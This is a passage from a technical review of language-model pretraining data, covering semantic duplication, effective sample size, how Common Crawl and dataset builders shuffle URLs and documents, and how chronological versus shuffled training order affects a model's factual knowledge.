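Some of the acceleration may come from ordinary near-duplicates that the original deduplication missed. If every document had exactly one close copy in the full collection, a random sample of 1 million documents would include the copies of only about 0.5% of them, while a sample of 100 million would include the copies of more than half. Embeddings can also place two documents close together because they share a subject, even if their facts differ. The measurements show that small samples understate the overlap in large collections, but not how much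 of that overlap is true semantic duplication.

### Training from limited pools

The researchers tested the effect on training by creating pools of between 100,000 and 100 million documents. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from these pools, so the same document could come up repeatedly. They then compared these models with others trained on almost entirely unrepeated text.

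Training on a small pool of data did little harm to the smallest models, but the harm grew rapidly with model size. Developers often train a series of small models to predict how well a large one will perform. If they use the same limited pool throughout, they can overestimate the large model's performance.

Part of the reason is that larger models train on more text, so they repeat each document more often. If documents average 1,000 tokens and models get 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model draws about 680,000 documents from a pool of 100,000, so it trains on each one about seven times on average. The largest draws about 6.9 million and trains on each one about 69 times. This experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of repetition.

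The runs also used exact repeats as a stand-in for semantic duplicates, because the researchers couldn't afford to train models large enough to treat translations like copies. They describe this as a worst-case test. A paraphrase gives a model some new wording to learn from, and in experiments by Shilov and colleagues, paraphrases added much less to memorisation than exact copies did. Nobody has yet shown that semantic duplicates cause the same penalty as exact repeats.

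### Effective sample size

The researchers use a formula to estimate how much independent information a collection provides. Suppose a model trains on *n* documents that express *K* equally common meanings. The effective number of documents is approximately

*n*ₑff = *n*/(1 + ρ(*n* − 1)/*K*),

where ρ measures how similar the gradients are for two documents with the same meaning, after subtracting the average gradient of all documents. If ρ is 0, rewordings are as useful as unrelated documents. If it is 1, they act as exact copies.

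For example, a collection might contain 1 billion documents with 100 million distinct meanings, so each meaning occurs about ten times. If ρ is 0.1, the denominator is about 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, and the collection provides as much independent signal as 500 million documents. If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is about 6, and the effective number falls to about 167 million. A model that is better at recognising shared meaning gets less new information from the same documents.

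Adding more rewordings brings diminishing returns. With 100 million meanings and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number cannot exceed 200 million, however many documents the collection contains. Because adding a document never reduces the effective number, the formula can account for wasted training but not for the damage that exact repetition caused in the experiments with small repeated pools.

*K* is unknown in a real collection, so the researchers estimate it from the similarity between nearest neighbours. Suppose the average similarity is 0.70 in a sample without duplicates and 0.76 in a sample of a million documents from the collection. If duplicates have a similarity of 1, about 20% of the documents must have a duplicate in the sample, because 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76. The estimate of *K* is then 1 million divided by −ln(0.8), or about 4.5 million.

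On the limited-pool runs, a formula for the extra loss had an average error of 0.77% when it used the true pool size and 0.90% when it used the estimated size. The estimation method therefore works well for exact repeats, which are easy to recognise. Semantic duplicates have lower and more varied similarities, so applying the method to them would first require measuring those similarities on known examples, such as translations.

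The researchers didn't measure ρ for independent reports of the same event. Such reports share some facts but add different details, so their gradients are probably less similar than those of a text and its translation. Even if a topic burst contains no textual copies, a capable model may learn much less from the five-hundredth report than from the first.

### Why do the results disagree?

These experiments suggest that repetition can harm models, yet deduplicating FineWeb across all its snapshots produced worse models than deduplicating each snapshot separately. One reason is that FineWeb's test models saw few repeats, since even a page captured in every snapshot would appear in their training data less than twice on average. Based on the trend from the 2026 experiment, about 30 repeats would do the most harm to models of their size, so deduplicating across snapshots could prevent little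 damage.

Deduplication also changes the mix of texts in the data. In the controlled experiments, the researchers chose the repeated documents at random, so they were no better or worse on average than the rest. In web data, removing extra copies gives more weight to pages that had no duplicates, and these pages tend to be worse. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the reduced repetition and the change in the mix.

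The effect of deduplication also depends on what replaces the removed text. Muennighoff and colleagues removed every document that shared a 100-character passage with another, which cut their C4 data from about 178 billion tokens to 21 billion. To train for 84 billion tokens, they had to go through the remaining documents four times. Training on the deduplicated data did not improve the average score on 19 language tasks. C4's builders had already removed many repeated passages, so the strict search may have removed mostly useful text. Filtering helped more on a noisier dataset.

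The measured effect of duplication also depends on the text used to test the model. A held-out set that shares documents with the training data can make duplication look beneficial, as in the C4 experiments on memorisation. Repeating a specialised collection may improve a model in that field even if it does little for general text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that developers can reuse a scarce collection, such as text in a less common language, 15 to 20 times if they mix it with plenty of general text.

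The best number of repeats depends on model size. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, repeated 100 million tokens from Proof-Pile-2, a mathematical dataset, and mixed them with general web text. On held-out mathematics, models with 50 million parameters did better after 16 passes than after eight, but models with 80 million did better after eight. At 520 million parameters, the loss was about 0.5 higher after 16 passes than after eight, making perplexity about 1.7 times as high, even though the longer runs used twice as many training tokens. Four passes were also worse than eight. Choosing the repeat count by testing only the smallest models would therefore have doubled the large model's training compute and made its results worse.

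## How URLs and documents are put in random order

Shuffling changes only how far apart related texts are, not how often each text is repeated. It can happen when a crawler plans and saves its visits, when a dataset builder prepares a list of links to download, and again just before training. An early shuffle often covers only part of the data, so it doesn't guarantee well-mixed batches later.

### Segments, partitions and files

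Common Crawl divides the fetch list for each monthly crawl into 100 *segments*. According to Nagel, the crawler fetches them one after another over 14 days, so each takes a little over three hours. Each segment has 40 *partitions*, and all of a host's URLs in that segment go into the same one. A single program fetches the whole partition, so it can space out its requests to a host without coordinating with the programs that fetch the other 39. The URLs within a partition are in random order, which keeps the program from requesting a site's pages in one long run.

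After fetching a segment, the crawler shuffles the records and chooses a WARC file for each one by hashing its URL, as Nagel explained in his exchange with Thrush. The URLs of two recipes from the same site have unrelated hashes, so the recipes usually end up in different files.

*Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (Thompson, 2024) lists 3.4 billion pages in 90,000 files for a crawl from autumn 2023. That is about 900 files in each of the crawl's 100 segments, and 38,000 pages per file. Each file is roughly a random sample of its segment but contains nothing from the other segments. The crawler fetched all the pages in a file within the same few hours. It also keeps up to 100 or 200 of a host's URLs together, so a small site may be in only one segment.

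Suppose a local newspaper has 150 pages in this crawl, all in one segment. Taking a single segment as a 1% sample gives a 1% chance of getting all 150 pages and a 99% chance of getting none. Picking 900 of the 90,000 files at random also samples 1% of the crawl, but it gives about a 75% chance of getting at least one of the pages and will rarely yield more than five. Nagel therefore advised Thrush to select files at random.

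The crawler chooses its URLs in advance but saves each page as it is at the time of the visit, so the news in a segment depends on when the segment was crawled. If an earthquake happens on the fifth day of a crawl, only newspaper home pages in segments after the first 30 or so can include news of it.

Several earlier studies had used 1% of an archive, apparently a single segment in at least one case, so Thompson measured how well segments represent the whole. For four archives from 2019 to 2023, he ranked the 100 most common pairs of declared and detected file types by frequency in each segment and in the complete archive. The rank correlations between segment and archive ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 and averaged about 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orders.

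These correlations are high, but file types are a coarse measure. Two segments could contain the same proportions of HTML and PDF files and still cover different news stories. A segment may also be typical in one respect but not in another. In the 2019 archive, the five segments that best matched the whole by file type matched its mix of languages only slightly better than average. Thompson found that language was the most reliable guide for choosing a representative segment.

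### Shuffling links before a download

People who download pages themselves often start with links that are sorted, such as by site or date. Shuffling the links before downloading, as Gokaslan and Cohen did for OpenWebText, has practical advantages.

One reason to shuffle URLs is to spread the load on servers. Suppose a list contains 1,000 links to each of 1,000 sites, and a program requests 100 pages at a time. If the list is sorted by site, all 100 requests usually go to the same server, which may slow down or block the program. If the list is shuffled, they go to about 95 servers on average.

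Shuffling doesn't limit how many requests a site receives, though. If half the links lead to one site, about half the requests will go there. Machines working through separate parts of a shuffled list may also contact the same server at the same time, and each has to look up the host's address and fetch its robots.txt file. Common Crawl avoids this overlap and repeated work by partitioning the URLs in each segment so that one program gets all of a host's URLs.

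Shuffling also makes an unfinished download more useful. If a program stops 30% of the way through a list in date order, the dataset contains only the oldest links. If the list is in random order, the program will have tried about 300 of the 1,000 links to each site, give or take 15. Similarly, if one machine fails while working through a shuffled list, the dataset loses a random selection of links rather than what might be a whole year of them.

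The downloaded pages can still be a biased sample, because old links are more likely to be dead and some sites block automated visits. The documents may also end up in a different order from the links, since a program that saves pages as they arrive will put pages from fast servers ahead of pages from slow ones.

### The shuffle before training

Text extraction and filtering usually leave documents in the order a program processed them, so builders often shuffle again before training. In the Hugging Face discussion *Were the documents shuffled before the dataset was split into shards?*, the user yury-zyphra asked the DCLM team whether one of the dataset's ten shards was a representative sample of its roughly 3 billion documents.

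The maintainers replied that they had written documents into files as they read them from Common Crawl's WARC files. They then shuffled the files and divided them into shards, but left the documents within each file in their original order. They did the global shuffle after filtering and tokenisation. They warned that one shard was therefore not quite a random sample of 300 million documents.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If each file contains *m* documents, and ρ is the correlation between documents in the same file, sampling whole files multiplies the variance of an estimate by about

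1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With 10,000 documents per file and a ρ of only 0.001, the variance is 11 times as high. A shard of 300 million documents would then measure a subject's share of the dataset about as precisely as 27 million documents chosen individually, which is still more than enough for most statistics. Training on the files in order is riskier, because related documents could end up in the same batch.

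Shuffling whole documents may not be enough if some are very long. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that the training loss of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, became noisier after the team changed the program that loads the data. The new program read each document's token sequences in order, so one long, low-quality code file could fill an entire batch of 2.36 million tokens, or about 576 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Before restarting training, the team shuffled the individual sequences, which took about an hour, and the loss curve became smooth.

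### Hashes, piles and buffers

One way to shuffle pages is to add a *seed* (a number chosen in advance) to each URL, hash the result and sort the pages by hash. Anyone with the same URLs and seed can reproduce the order, and a different seed gives a new one. Removing pages later doesn't change the relative order of the rest.

This method doesn't scatter repeated URLs. If a collection contains 96 captures of one page, they all get the same hash and end up next to each other. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2008) points out the same problem with the random-sort option of GNU sort, a common command-line tool. The option shuffles lines properly only if none occurs twice, so he numbers the lines first to make each one unique. For web pages, adding the capture time to the URL before hashing should have the same effect.

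A second method uses random numbers instead of hashes and works for collections too large for a computer's memory. Jane Street's *how to shuffle a big dataset*, a post by a trading firm that trains models on its own data, describes it in two passes:

1. The program reads the documents in order and adds each one to a randomly chosen pile on disk.
2. It loads one pile at a time into memory, shuffles it and adds it to the output.

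The result is a global shuffle, in which every order of the documents is equally likely. The method is like giving each document a random number between 0 and 1 and sorting by that number. With 1,000 piles, choosing a pile is like sorting by the first three decimal places, and shuffling within the pile is like sorting by the rest.

The piles vary in size, and each has to fit in memory. Dividing 10 million documents among 1,000 piles gives an average of 10,000 per pile, with a standard deviation of about 100. If memory can hold 10,600 documents, the chance that at least one pile will be too large is about one in a million.

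The method is fast because it mostly reads and writes long stretches of data. Jane Street tested it on 220 million examples in compressed files. Fetching the examples one by one in random order would have taken 2.75 years, while the two-pass method took about a day. Lemire (2010) traces similar procedures to papers from the early 1960s. More recently, Cerebras used the method with 20 piles to shuffle SlimPajama, and set aside the first 0.17% of each shuffled pile as held-out text (*shuffle_holdout* in the SlimPajama source code).

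A *shuffle buffer* avoids the extra pass by mixing documents as they stream into training. The program fills a buffer with, say, 100,000 documents, then repeatedly sends a random one to the model and replaces it with the next document from the stream. The open-source project Marin added a buffer of this size while replicating a DCLM model. Buffers work well when runs of related documents are much shorter than the buffer. Jane Street gives the example that a buffer of 10,000 would be far too small for 50,000 pictures of cats followed by 50,000 of dogs.

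### One event in ten million pages

Suppose a stream of 10 million pages contains 10,000 consecutive pages about one event. The model trains on batches of 1,000 pages, so the stream provides 10,000 batches. If the pages about the event start at the beginning of a batch, they fill ten batches in a row, and the other 9,990 don't mention the event.

A global shuffle gives an average of one event page per batch. About 37% of batches have none, another 37% have one, and the rest have two or more. The batch with the most would probably have only six or seven.

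With a buffer of *B* pages, the result depends on how full of event pages the buffer gets. At first, nearly every page that leaves is about something else, so the event pages accumulate. As their share of the buffer grows, more of them leave. After *x* event pages have entered, the buffer holds about

*B* × (1 − e^(−*x*/*B*))

of them. For a buffer of 100,000 and all 10,000 event pages, this comes to 9,516, or 9.5% of the buffer. The next batch therefore contains about 95 event pages. The number then falls by about 1% per batch and takes some 70 batches to halve.

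The table compares several methods. The two that use files are compared on the assumption that each file has 10,000 pages and that the event fills exactly one file.

| Method | Event pages in a batch at the peak | Batches that hold 90% of the event |
|---|---|---|
| No shuffle | 1,000 | 9 |
| Shuffle the order of the files | 1,000 | 9 |
| Buffer of 10,000 pages | about 630 | 28 |
| Buffer of 100,000 pages | about 95 | 235 |
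| Buffer of 1 million pages | about 10 | 2,300 |
| Shuffle the order of the files, then read 100 at once | 10 | 900 |
| Global shuffle | 1 on average | about 9,000 |

The 100,000-page buffer reduces the peak by more than 90%, but most of the event pages still fall within about 2% of training. Reading 100 files at once needs hardly any memory and lowers the peak much further, because each batch takes only ten pages from each file. If the stream consisted of ten equal snapshots, even a perfect shuffle within each would put about ten event pages in every batch from one snapshot and none in batches from the others.

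### When a shuffle goes wrong

Some mistakes happen before shuffling, when a dataset builder treats a convenient part of the data as a random sample. Common Crawl's URL index, for example, consists of 300 files in alphabetical order. It reverses host names, so w3.org appears as "org,w3" among other .org sites. A single file has about 12 million entries, but it may contain many sites from one domain ending and none from most others. The mailing-list exchange *List of 1,000 websites* links to a ready-made query that picks URLs at random from another version of the index.

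Taking the first few shards of a dataset can cause the same problem. If the files are sorted by date, the first shards contain only the oldest pages. In *Random sampling from Common Crawl data* (PythonGuru, 2015), Tom Morris suggested choosing files at random once and saving the list, so that anyone can repeat the work on the same sample.

Shuffling only the file names takes almost no time, but as the table shows, it moves a burst to another part of training without breaking it up. Ray's *Shuffling data*, a guide to software for processing data on many machines, includes this method among several options and explains that finer control takes more memory and time. An older version of the guide describes a global shuffle as the slowest option because it has to move data between machines.

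Reading many files at once works best if they are the same size. Modern Descartes' *How to shuffle in TensorFlow* illustrates that otherwise the smaller files run out first, so the end of the stream comes entirely from the largest one. If that file holds a month of coverage of one war, the last documents the model trains on will all be about that war.

Seeds can also cause problems. If a developer uses the same order for every pass over the data, the same documents share a batch each time, so the SmolLM3 team chose a new seed for each pass. If several machines shuffle the full list with the same seed and all start at the top, they train on the same documents at the same time. But if each machine takes a different part of the shuffled list, they all need the same seed, because otherwise their parts would overlap and leave some documents out.

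A weak formula can leave data poorly mixed even when every document appears exactly once. Marin found this while training a model with 32 billion parameters. To avoid storing a huge shuffled list, its program calculated which item to read at position *x* from

*p*(*x*) = (*ax* + *b*) mod *N*,

where *N* is the number of items and *a* has no common factor with *N*. This amounts to moving through the data in steps of *a* and returning to the start after reaching the end. If *a* were 3 in the example of 10 million pages, the program would read every third page and go through the collection three times. The event would then form three solid runs of about 3,333 pages each.

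Near the end of training, Marin's training loss suddenly moved to a different level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text didn't change. The developers had seen this pattern before when they changed the data mixture, but this time the mixture was the same. They concluded that the shuffling formula was probably putting related items together.

They replaced it with a *Feistel* shuffle, which scrambles the position number itself. The program writes the number in binary and splits it into a left and a right half. It calculates a scrambled value from the right half and a secret key, then flips each bit in the left half where the scrambled value has a 1. It then swaps the halves and repeats the process with another key.

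For example, position 9 is 1001 in binary, with halves 10 and 01. If the scrambled value of 01 is 11, the left half becomes 01. Swapping the halves then gives 0101, or 5. Each round is reversible because the program can use the unchanged half to recalculate the scrambled value and undo the flips. Two positions therefore never lead to the same item, and the program still doesn't need to store a list.

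When the developers repeated the last stage of training with the new shuffle, the jump in the loss disappeared. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) credits the shuffle with fixing the problem completely. But the second run also used different mathematical data, so its better benchmark scores can't be attributed to the shuffle alone.

Builders can catch many of these problems before training by counting how many documents in each batch share a label, such as a site, a month or a keyword. In a good shuffle, the variance of these counts is close to their average if the label is rare. In the example of 10 million pages, both are about 1 after a global shuffle. The variance is about 48 with a buffer of 100,000 pages and 999 with no shuffle. This test doesn't detect missing or repeated documents, so it also helps to compare the complete list of document identifiers before and after the shuffle.

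### Shuffled sentences

Shuffling text in units that are too small can destroy information that a model needs. The One Billion Word Benchmark, a dataset from 2013, was for years a standard test for language models. Its creators took text from a 2011 collection of news articles, removed repeated sentences and put the rest in random order, so the articles were no longer connected texts.

Suppose an article reads, "The council elected Maria Lopez as mayor on Tuesday. She promised to reopen the bridge." After the sentences are separated, nothing before the second one shows who "she" is. A model trained on such data can learn grammar and common phrases, but the data has no examples of how a person or an argument carries over from one sentence to the next. A longer context window wouldn't help, because the neighbouring sentences come from unrelated articles.

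The random order also did not make the benchmark less dated. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *No News is Good News*, point out that it contains outdated references to current events. They trained models on Common Crawl text from different years and found that those trained on later text performed worse on the benchmark, as the web moved away from the news of 2011.

Modern pipelines keep sentences together but often shuffle fixed-length pieces of text. *Optimizing Packing and Shuffling Strategies for Enhanced Performance in Generative Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) notes that this can also break up the context within a document. The damage depends on the size of the pieces. A model with a 4,096-token context length can't look from one 4,096-token window into the next, so shuffling whole windows removes no context. Shuffling 100-token pieces and then joining them into windows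 of that length would leave about 40 unrelated fragments in each.

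## What document order does to a model's knowledge

Shuffling changes which documents a model has processed most recently, even though the training set stays the same. This could affect the model's knowledge at the end of training, because an update that lowers the loss on one subject can raise it on another.

No published experiment seems to have tested URL-order randomisation by itself, so the evidence is indirect and comes from experiments that rearranged documents, windows or whole snapshots. A direct test would involve downloading the same links in sorted and random order, then training one model on each set of pages in the order they arrived. Most developers shuffle the pages again before training, which would hide most of the difference.

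### Why developers shuffle

Suppose 1% of a collection is about an earthquake and each batch holds 1,000 documents. A random batch contains about ten earthquake stories and a small sample of everything else, so each update improves the model on roughly the whole collection. In a sorted stream, a batch may contain only earthquake stories. Its update improves the model on those stories but can make it worse at other text, such as recipes, because the batch contains no other documents to counteract the change. A long run of such batches can change the parameters a lot before another recipe appears.

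Sorting can unintentionally cluster topics. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, cut the Pile into 2,048-token samples and trained models on the same samples in different orders. In random order, the mix of sources stayed nearly constant throughout training. Sorting by word frequency moved much of the code to the beginning, medical abstracts towards the middle and much of the web text to the end.

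Random order makes forgetting less likely because common subjects keep returning, but models still forget some facts in ordinary pretraining. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and found that it learned and forgot facts throughout training. It even forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times within one interval. It learned the highest percentage of new facts in the last 20,000 steps. In Wei and colleagues' *Hubble* experiments, text seen late in training also had the strongest effect on memorisation.

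Random order isn't always the most efficient choice. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained more than 200 models to test several ways of moving from easy to hard text in *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025). The successful methods reached the random baseline's performance in 18–45% fewer steps, but their advantage usually shrank by the end of training. Starting with easy text and then switching to random order gave lasting improvements of up to 3.5%. Elgaar and Amiri found that sorted orders made training more stable in their smallest models, but the difference had mostly disappeared at 410 million parameters. These experiments sorted text by difficulty, so they provide little evidence about whether order affects a model's memory of a particular event.

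### Training on the web in date order

In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) compared chronological and shuffled training at a realistic scale. They trained two 6-billion-parameter models, each on 2.5 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. One was trained on snapshots from 2020 to 2024, all shuffled together, and the other on snapshots from 2018 to 2025 in date order, with about 315 billion tokens per year.

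The team saved the ordered model at the end of each year's data and finished training each saved version with a *cooldown*, 30,000 further steps with a falling learning rate. They compared these versions with shuffled versions trained on the same number of tokens. On OLMES, a set of general benchmarks, the shuffled model scored higher for the first half of training. The ordered model caught up in the final third, and their final scores were about equal.

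The team then built KairosQA, a test of 7,167 facts whose answers changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. One question is who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year, and the answer is James Borrego for 2019 and Charles Lee for 2024. In the main version, the model ranks four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The wrong answers are often correct for nearby years.

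The shuffled model's scores peaked for questions about 2015 and 2020, then fell almost to chance for 2024, although its data included that year. Longer training barely changed this pattern. Open models such as Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 also scored lower on questions about recent years. By contrast, each version of the ordered model scored best on questions about the year just before its data ended.

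The final ordered model had lost some of its older knowledge, so the team tried to recover it by averaging the parameters of model versions from different years. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Year in the question | Final ordered model | Equal average of yearly versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1 | 29.7 |
| 2019 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
| 2020 | 32.4 | 26.9 |
| 2021 | 33.8 | 25.3 |
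| 2022 | 35.2 | 25.2 |
| 2023 | 38.2 | 24.4 |
| 2024 | 38.6 | 24.6 |
| 2025 | 38.3 | 23.7 |

Averaging made the model worse for every year. Mixing educational pages from 2020 into the final cooldown slightly improved its knowledge of older facts but lowered its scores for 2021 to 2025. More selective review may work better. *When to Review* (2026) describes a schedule that returns to examples the model retains poorly. This schedule recovered old knowledge that ordinary continued training had lost, and the model learned new facts at least as well as it did with ordinary training.

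### How much of the difference comes from order?

Besides being in a different order, the shuffled model's data covered fewer years, because the team had trained that model before the project began. They limited the comparison to questions about 2024 and earlier, but pages from 2025 also contain facts about 2024, and only the ordered model was trained on them.

The yearly versions make this less likely to explain the whole result, because a version that stopped before 2025 still did best near the end of its own data. The shuffled model should also have seen more text from 2024 than the ordered model. If its tokens were spread evenly over five years, it saw about 500 billion from each year, compared with 315 billion for the ordered model.

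Fabre and colleagues also investigated why the ordered model had lagged on general benchmarks midway through training. They took the version trained through the end of 2021 and ran its cooldown on pages from 2024 instead of 2021. It scored 73.2% on OLMES, compared with 71.7% after the usual cooldown. This suggests that newer snapshots are better training data, so the lag may come partly from the older snapshots rather than from chronological training.

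This result also complicates the main comparison, because the ordered model finished on the newest pages. But the cooldown test measured general ability, so it doesn't show why the shuffled model knew so little about 2024. A cleaner experiment would train both models on the same pages, with the same selection of pages in the cooldown.

### Are old facts repeated more often?

Fabre and colleagues suggest that shuffled models favour older facts because these recur in many snapshots. Suppose that each year from 2020 to 2024 adds 100 pages about that year, every page stays online, and a dataset builder takes one snapshot at the end of each year. Without deduplication across snapshots, the dataset contains 500 captures of the pages about 2020 but only 100 of those about 2024.

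After a global shuffle, 33% of the captures in a typical batch are about 2020 and 7% are about 2024. In date order, the totals are the same, but training ends on a snapshot with 100 pages about each year. In that snapshot, 20% of the pages are about 2024, three times the share in the shuffled stream. The real share may be higher still, because crawlers favour new pages and site owners replace old information.

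The team didn't count how often facts from each year occurred in their data, so they haven't tested this explanation directly. They removed paragraphs made up mostly of repeated lines, but don't say whether this filter compared different snapshots. Even a perfect filter would keep independently written pages about the same old fact.

Other evidence makes the explanation plausible. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training data strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. In KairosQA, the ordered model scored about 0.4 out of 1 when writing answers about the most popular tenth of subjects, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for the least popular half. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that models did better on historical and timeless questions in French than on recent ones, and also suggests repetition as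 a possible reason.

Repetition doesn't easily explain the separate peak at 2015, since pages about 2016 could have recurred just as often in snapshots from 2020 to 2024. The peak may partly reflect the mix of questions, which differed between years. For example, questions about head coaches made up 7% of the test for 2014 and 15% for 2024. Comparing two models on the same year avoids this problem.

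A model may also give an older answer even when it can produce the newer one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or company chief. The models gave the old answer in only 4–10% of the cases where they could produce the new one, and adding a date to the question corrected 61–81% of these errors. KairosQA questions already contain a year, so errors of this kind probably explain only a small part of the shuffled model's poor results.

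### Old versions of the same page

Deduplication can leave many versions of an edited page, and these affect how current a model seems. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on every version and called the month with the lowest average perplexity the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia.

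RedPajama's developers included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the RedPajama model's effective cutoff was around mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, which had collected old copies from other sites. Edits and small formatting differences kept deduplication from removing them.

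Removing duplicates can make the effective cutoff older. The Pile's creators deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and models trained on the Pile had an effective cutoff at almost exactly that month. Models trained on a deduplicated Pile had an earlier, less distinct cutoff, because deduplication had removed the extra March 2020 copies but left older, slightly different versions from the web.

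The estimate depends on what researchers measure. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 2022 there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs with those of present- and future-tense verbs. They took the model's current year to be the first year for which the past tense was less likely. Across 13 models, this differed from the training cutoff by an average of 10 months, compared with 2.7 years for the Wikipedia method. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose data ended in December 2023, the Wikipedia method gave May 2019 and the verb test gave 2022.

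The order of training stages also affected the verb test. OLMo 2, an open model, was trained first on a large general web collection and then on a smaller, higher-quality mixture. In the second stage, the estimated year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter version and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter version. Counts of years and verb tenses shifted in the same direction from the first collection to the second. The later data therefore had a strong influence despite its smaller size.

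### Chronological and shuffled biographies

*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) tests the effect of document order by training models on the same facts in different orders. The researchers invented 25,000 people and wrote 1,000 records about each, dated from 2000 to 2024. The records gave details such as the person's birthday, university and employer, some of which changed over time. The researchers trained models with 110 million to 682 million parameters, with records about more people for the larger models. Some models received each person's records in date order, and others received all the records shuffled.

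The ordered models did well on the period they had just trained on and quickly forgot earlier ones, and this happened on every pass through the data. The shuffled models did well on all the years tested, and even on batches they hadn't trained on yet, because each batch resembled the rest of the collection.

This result supports the idea that uneven repetition, rather than shuffling alone, causes a bias towards older facts. When the data covered the whole period and every person had the same number of records, models trained on shuffled data could answer questions about both old and recent years. But the biographies are much simpler than web pages, and the experiment didn't vary how often facts from each year appeared.

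The ordered models forgot more than the one trained on Common Crawl. A likely reason is that later web snapshots still contain many old pages, which repeat earlier facts. The biographies had no such repetition within a pass.

Zhao and Zhu also explain why ordered training can teach a model to ignore dates. If a person works at Google in every record within a short stretch of training, the model can predict the employer from the name alone, and the year doesn't improve the prediction. If a shuffled stretch contains equal numbers of records from the person's years at Google and at PepsiCo, the best prediction without the year gives each company a probability of one half. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and a model can reduce it to zero by using the year.

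An ordered model may therefore give the latest answer it learned, whichever year the question is about. This could explain part of the ordered Common Crawl model's advantage on recent questions, but probably not all of it, because the model still scored above chance on questions about earlier years, for which the latest answer was often wrong.

The ordered models were easier to update. To replace an old fact or add a new one, they needed 27–58% fewer training steps than the shuffled models. The researchers estimate the number of steps as

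*N* = *D*/(η × *A* × *G*),

where *D* measures how strongly the model prefers its old answer to the new one, η is the learning rate, *G* is the size of the first gradient, and *A* is a constant fitted to all the models. In the largest models trained without dates, the ordered version had a preference gap 1.10 times as large but a gradient 2.40 times as large. The formula predicts that it needs 46% as many steps. In the experiment, it needed 49 steps to replace a fact and the shuffled model needed 118, or 42% as many.

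Combining shuffled and date order gave some of the benefits of each. The researchers shuffled the older records and kept those from the most recent years in date order. The resulting model answered questions about both periods accurately and needed 16–44% fewer steps to update than one trained on fully shuffled records. They have not yet tested this order in pretraining on web pages.

### Traces of training order

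Models can also retain information about when they learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six datasets in sequence. Each dataset contained facts about different people under invented names. They then recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, as it processed questions about these people.

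The model's average activations for the six datasets lay along a line in the order it was trained on them. A simple classifier could tell names in the first dataset from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for names the classifier had not been trained on. Training the model again on an earlier dataset moved that dataset's average activation to the recent end of the line.

This trace persisted through 30 further passes over all six datasets mixed together. The classifier was then about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers mixed the datasets from the start, accuracy was 50%.

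If the same effect occurs in pretraining, a model trained on documents in date order might be able to identify which of two conflicting facts it learned later. In a shuffled run, the order of learning would reveal little about the documents' dates. However, the experiment used fine-tuning on short questions and answers, and did not test whether the model uses the order of learning to resolve conflicts.

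### Related documents in one window

Clustering has a different effect when related documents share a context window, because the model can use one to predict the next. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) grouped documents this way in *In-context Pretraining*. They converted 235 million web documents into embeddings and linked each one to its nearest neighbours. They then ordered the documents by moving from each one to its most similar unused neighbour, jumping elsewhere when none remained, and cut the sequence into windows of 8,192 tokens.

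Each document appeared only once. The text within each window was related, but each batch contained windows on varied subjects. The table compares this method with random order and with a simpler method that put each document beside its nearest neighbours but could repeat the same document many times.

| Test | Random order | Related documents, each used once | Related documents, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
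| Classifying text from 32 examples | 66.0 | 71.3 | 61.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 37.6 | 43.2 | 36.0 |
| Natural Questions, with relevant pages | 28.5 | 32.2 | 20.1 |
| Natural Questions, from memory | 17.0 | 17.0 | 13.5 |
| TriviaQA, with relevant pages | 48.1 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 49.3 | 48.0 | 40.2 |

Grouping related documents helped the model use information in its context window, but didn't improve its recall of facts from training. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model memorises less because it can rely on earlier documents in the window. The version with repeats did worse than random order on every test in the table, perhaps because it saw fewer different documents and overfitted to the ones repeated most often.

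### Why copies are different

Suppose two reporters write about a flood. The first writes that a bridge closed on Monday, and the second that it reopened three days later. The first report helps the model predict the second, but the model still has to connect the facts and handle new wording. If the second report were a copy of the first, the model could predict it by repeating each word.

An 8,192-token window could hold ten copies of an 800-token article. The model can predict the last nine by repeating the first, so most of the window teaches it little besides how to copy. If the copies are in separate windows, the model can't refer back to an earlier one and may instead memorise the article in its parameters.

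Shi and colleagues tested the effect of near-duplicates with 1.5-billion-parameter models. Training on documents in random order gave a perplexity of 8.2 on Wikipedia. Grouping related documents after removing near-duplicates lowered it to 7.3, but grouping them without removing near-duplicates gave 8.3, no better than random order.

### Clusters and in-context learning

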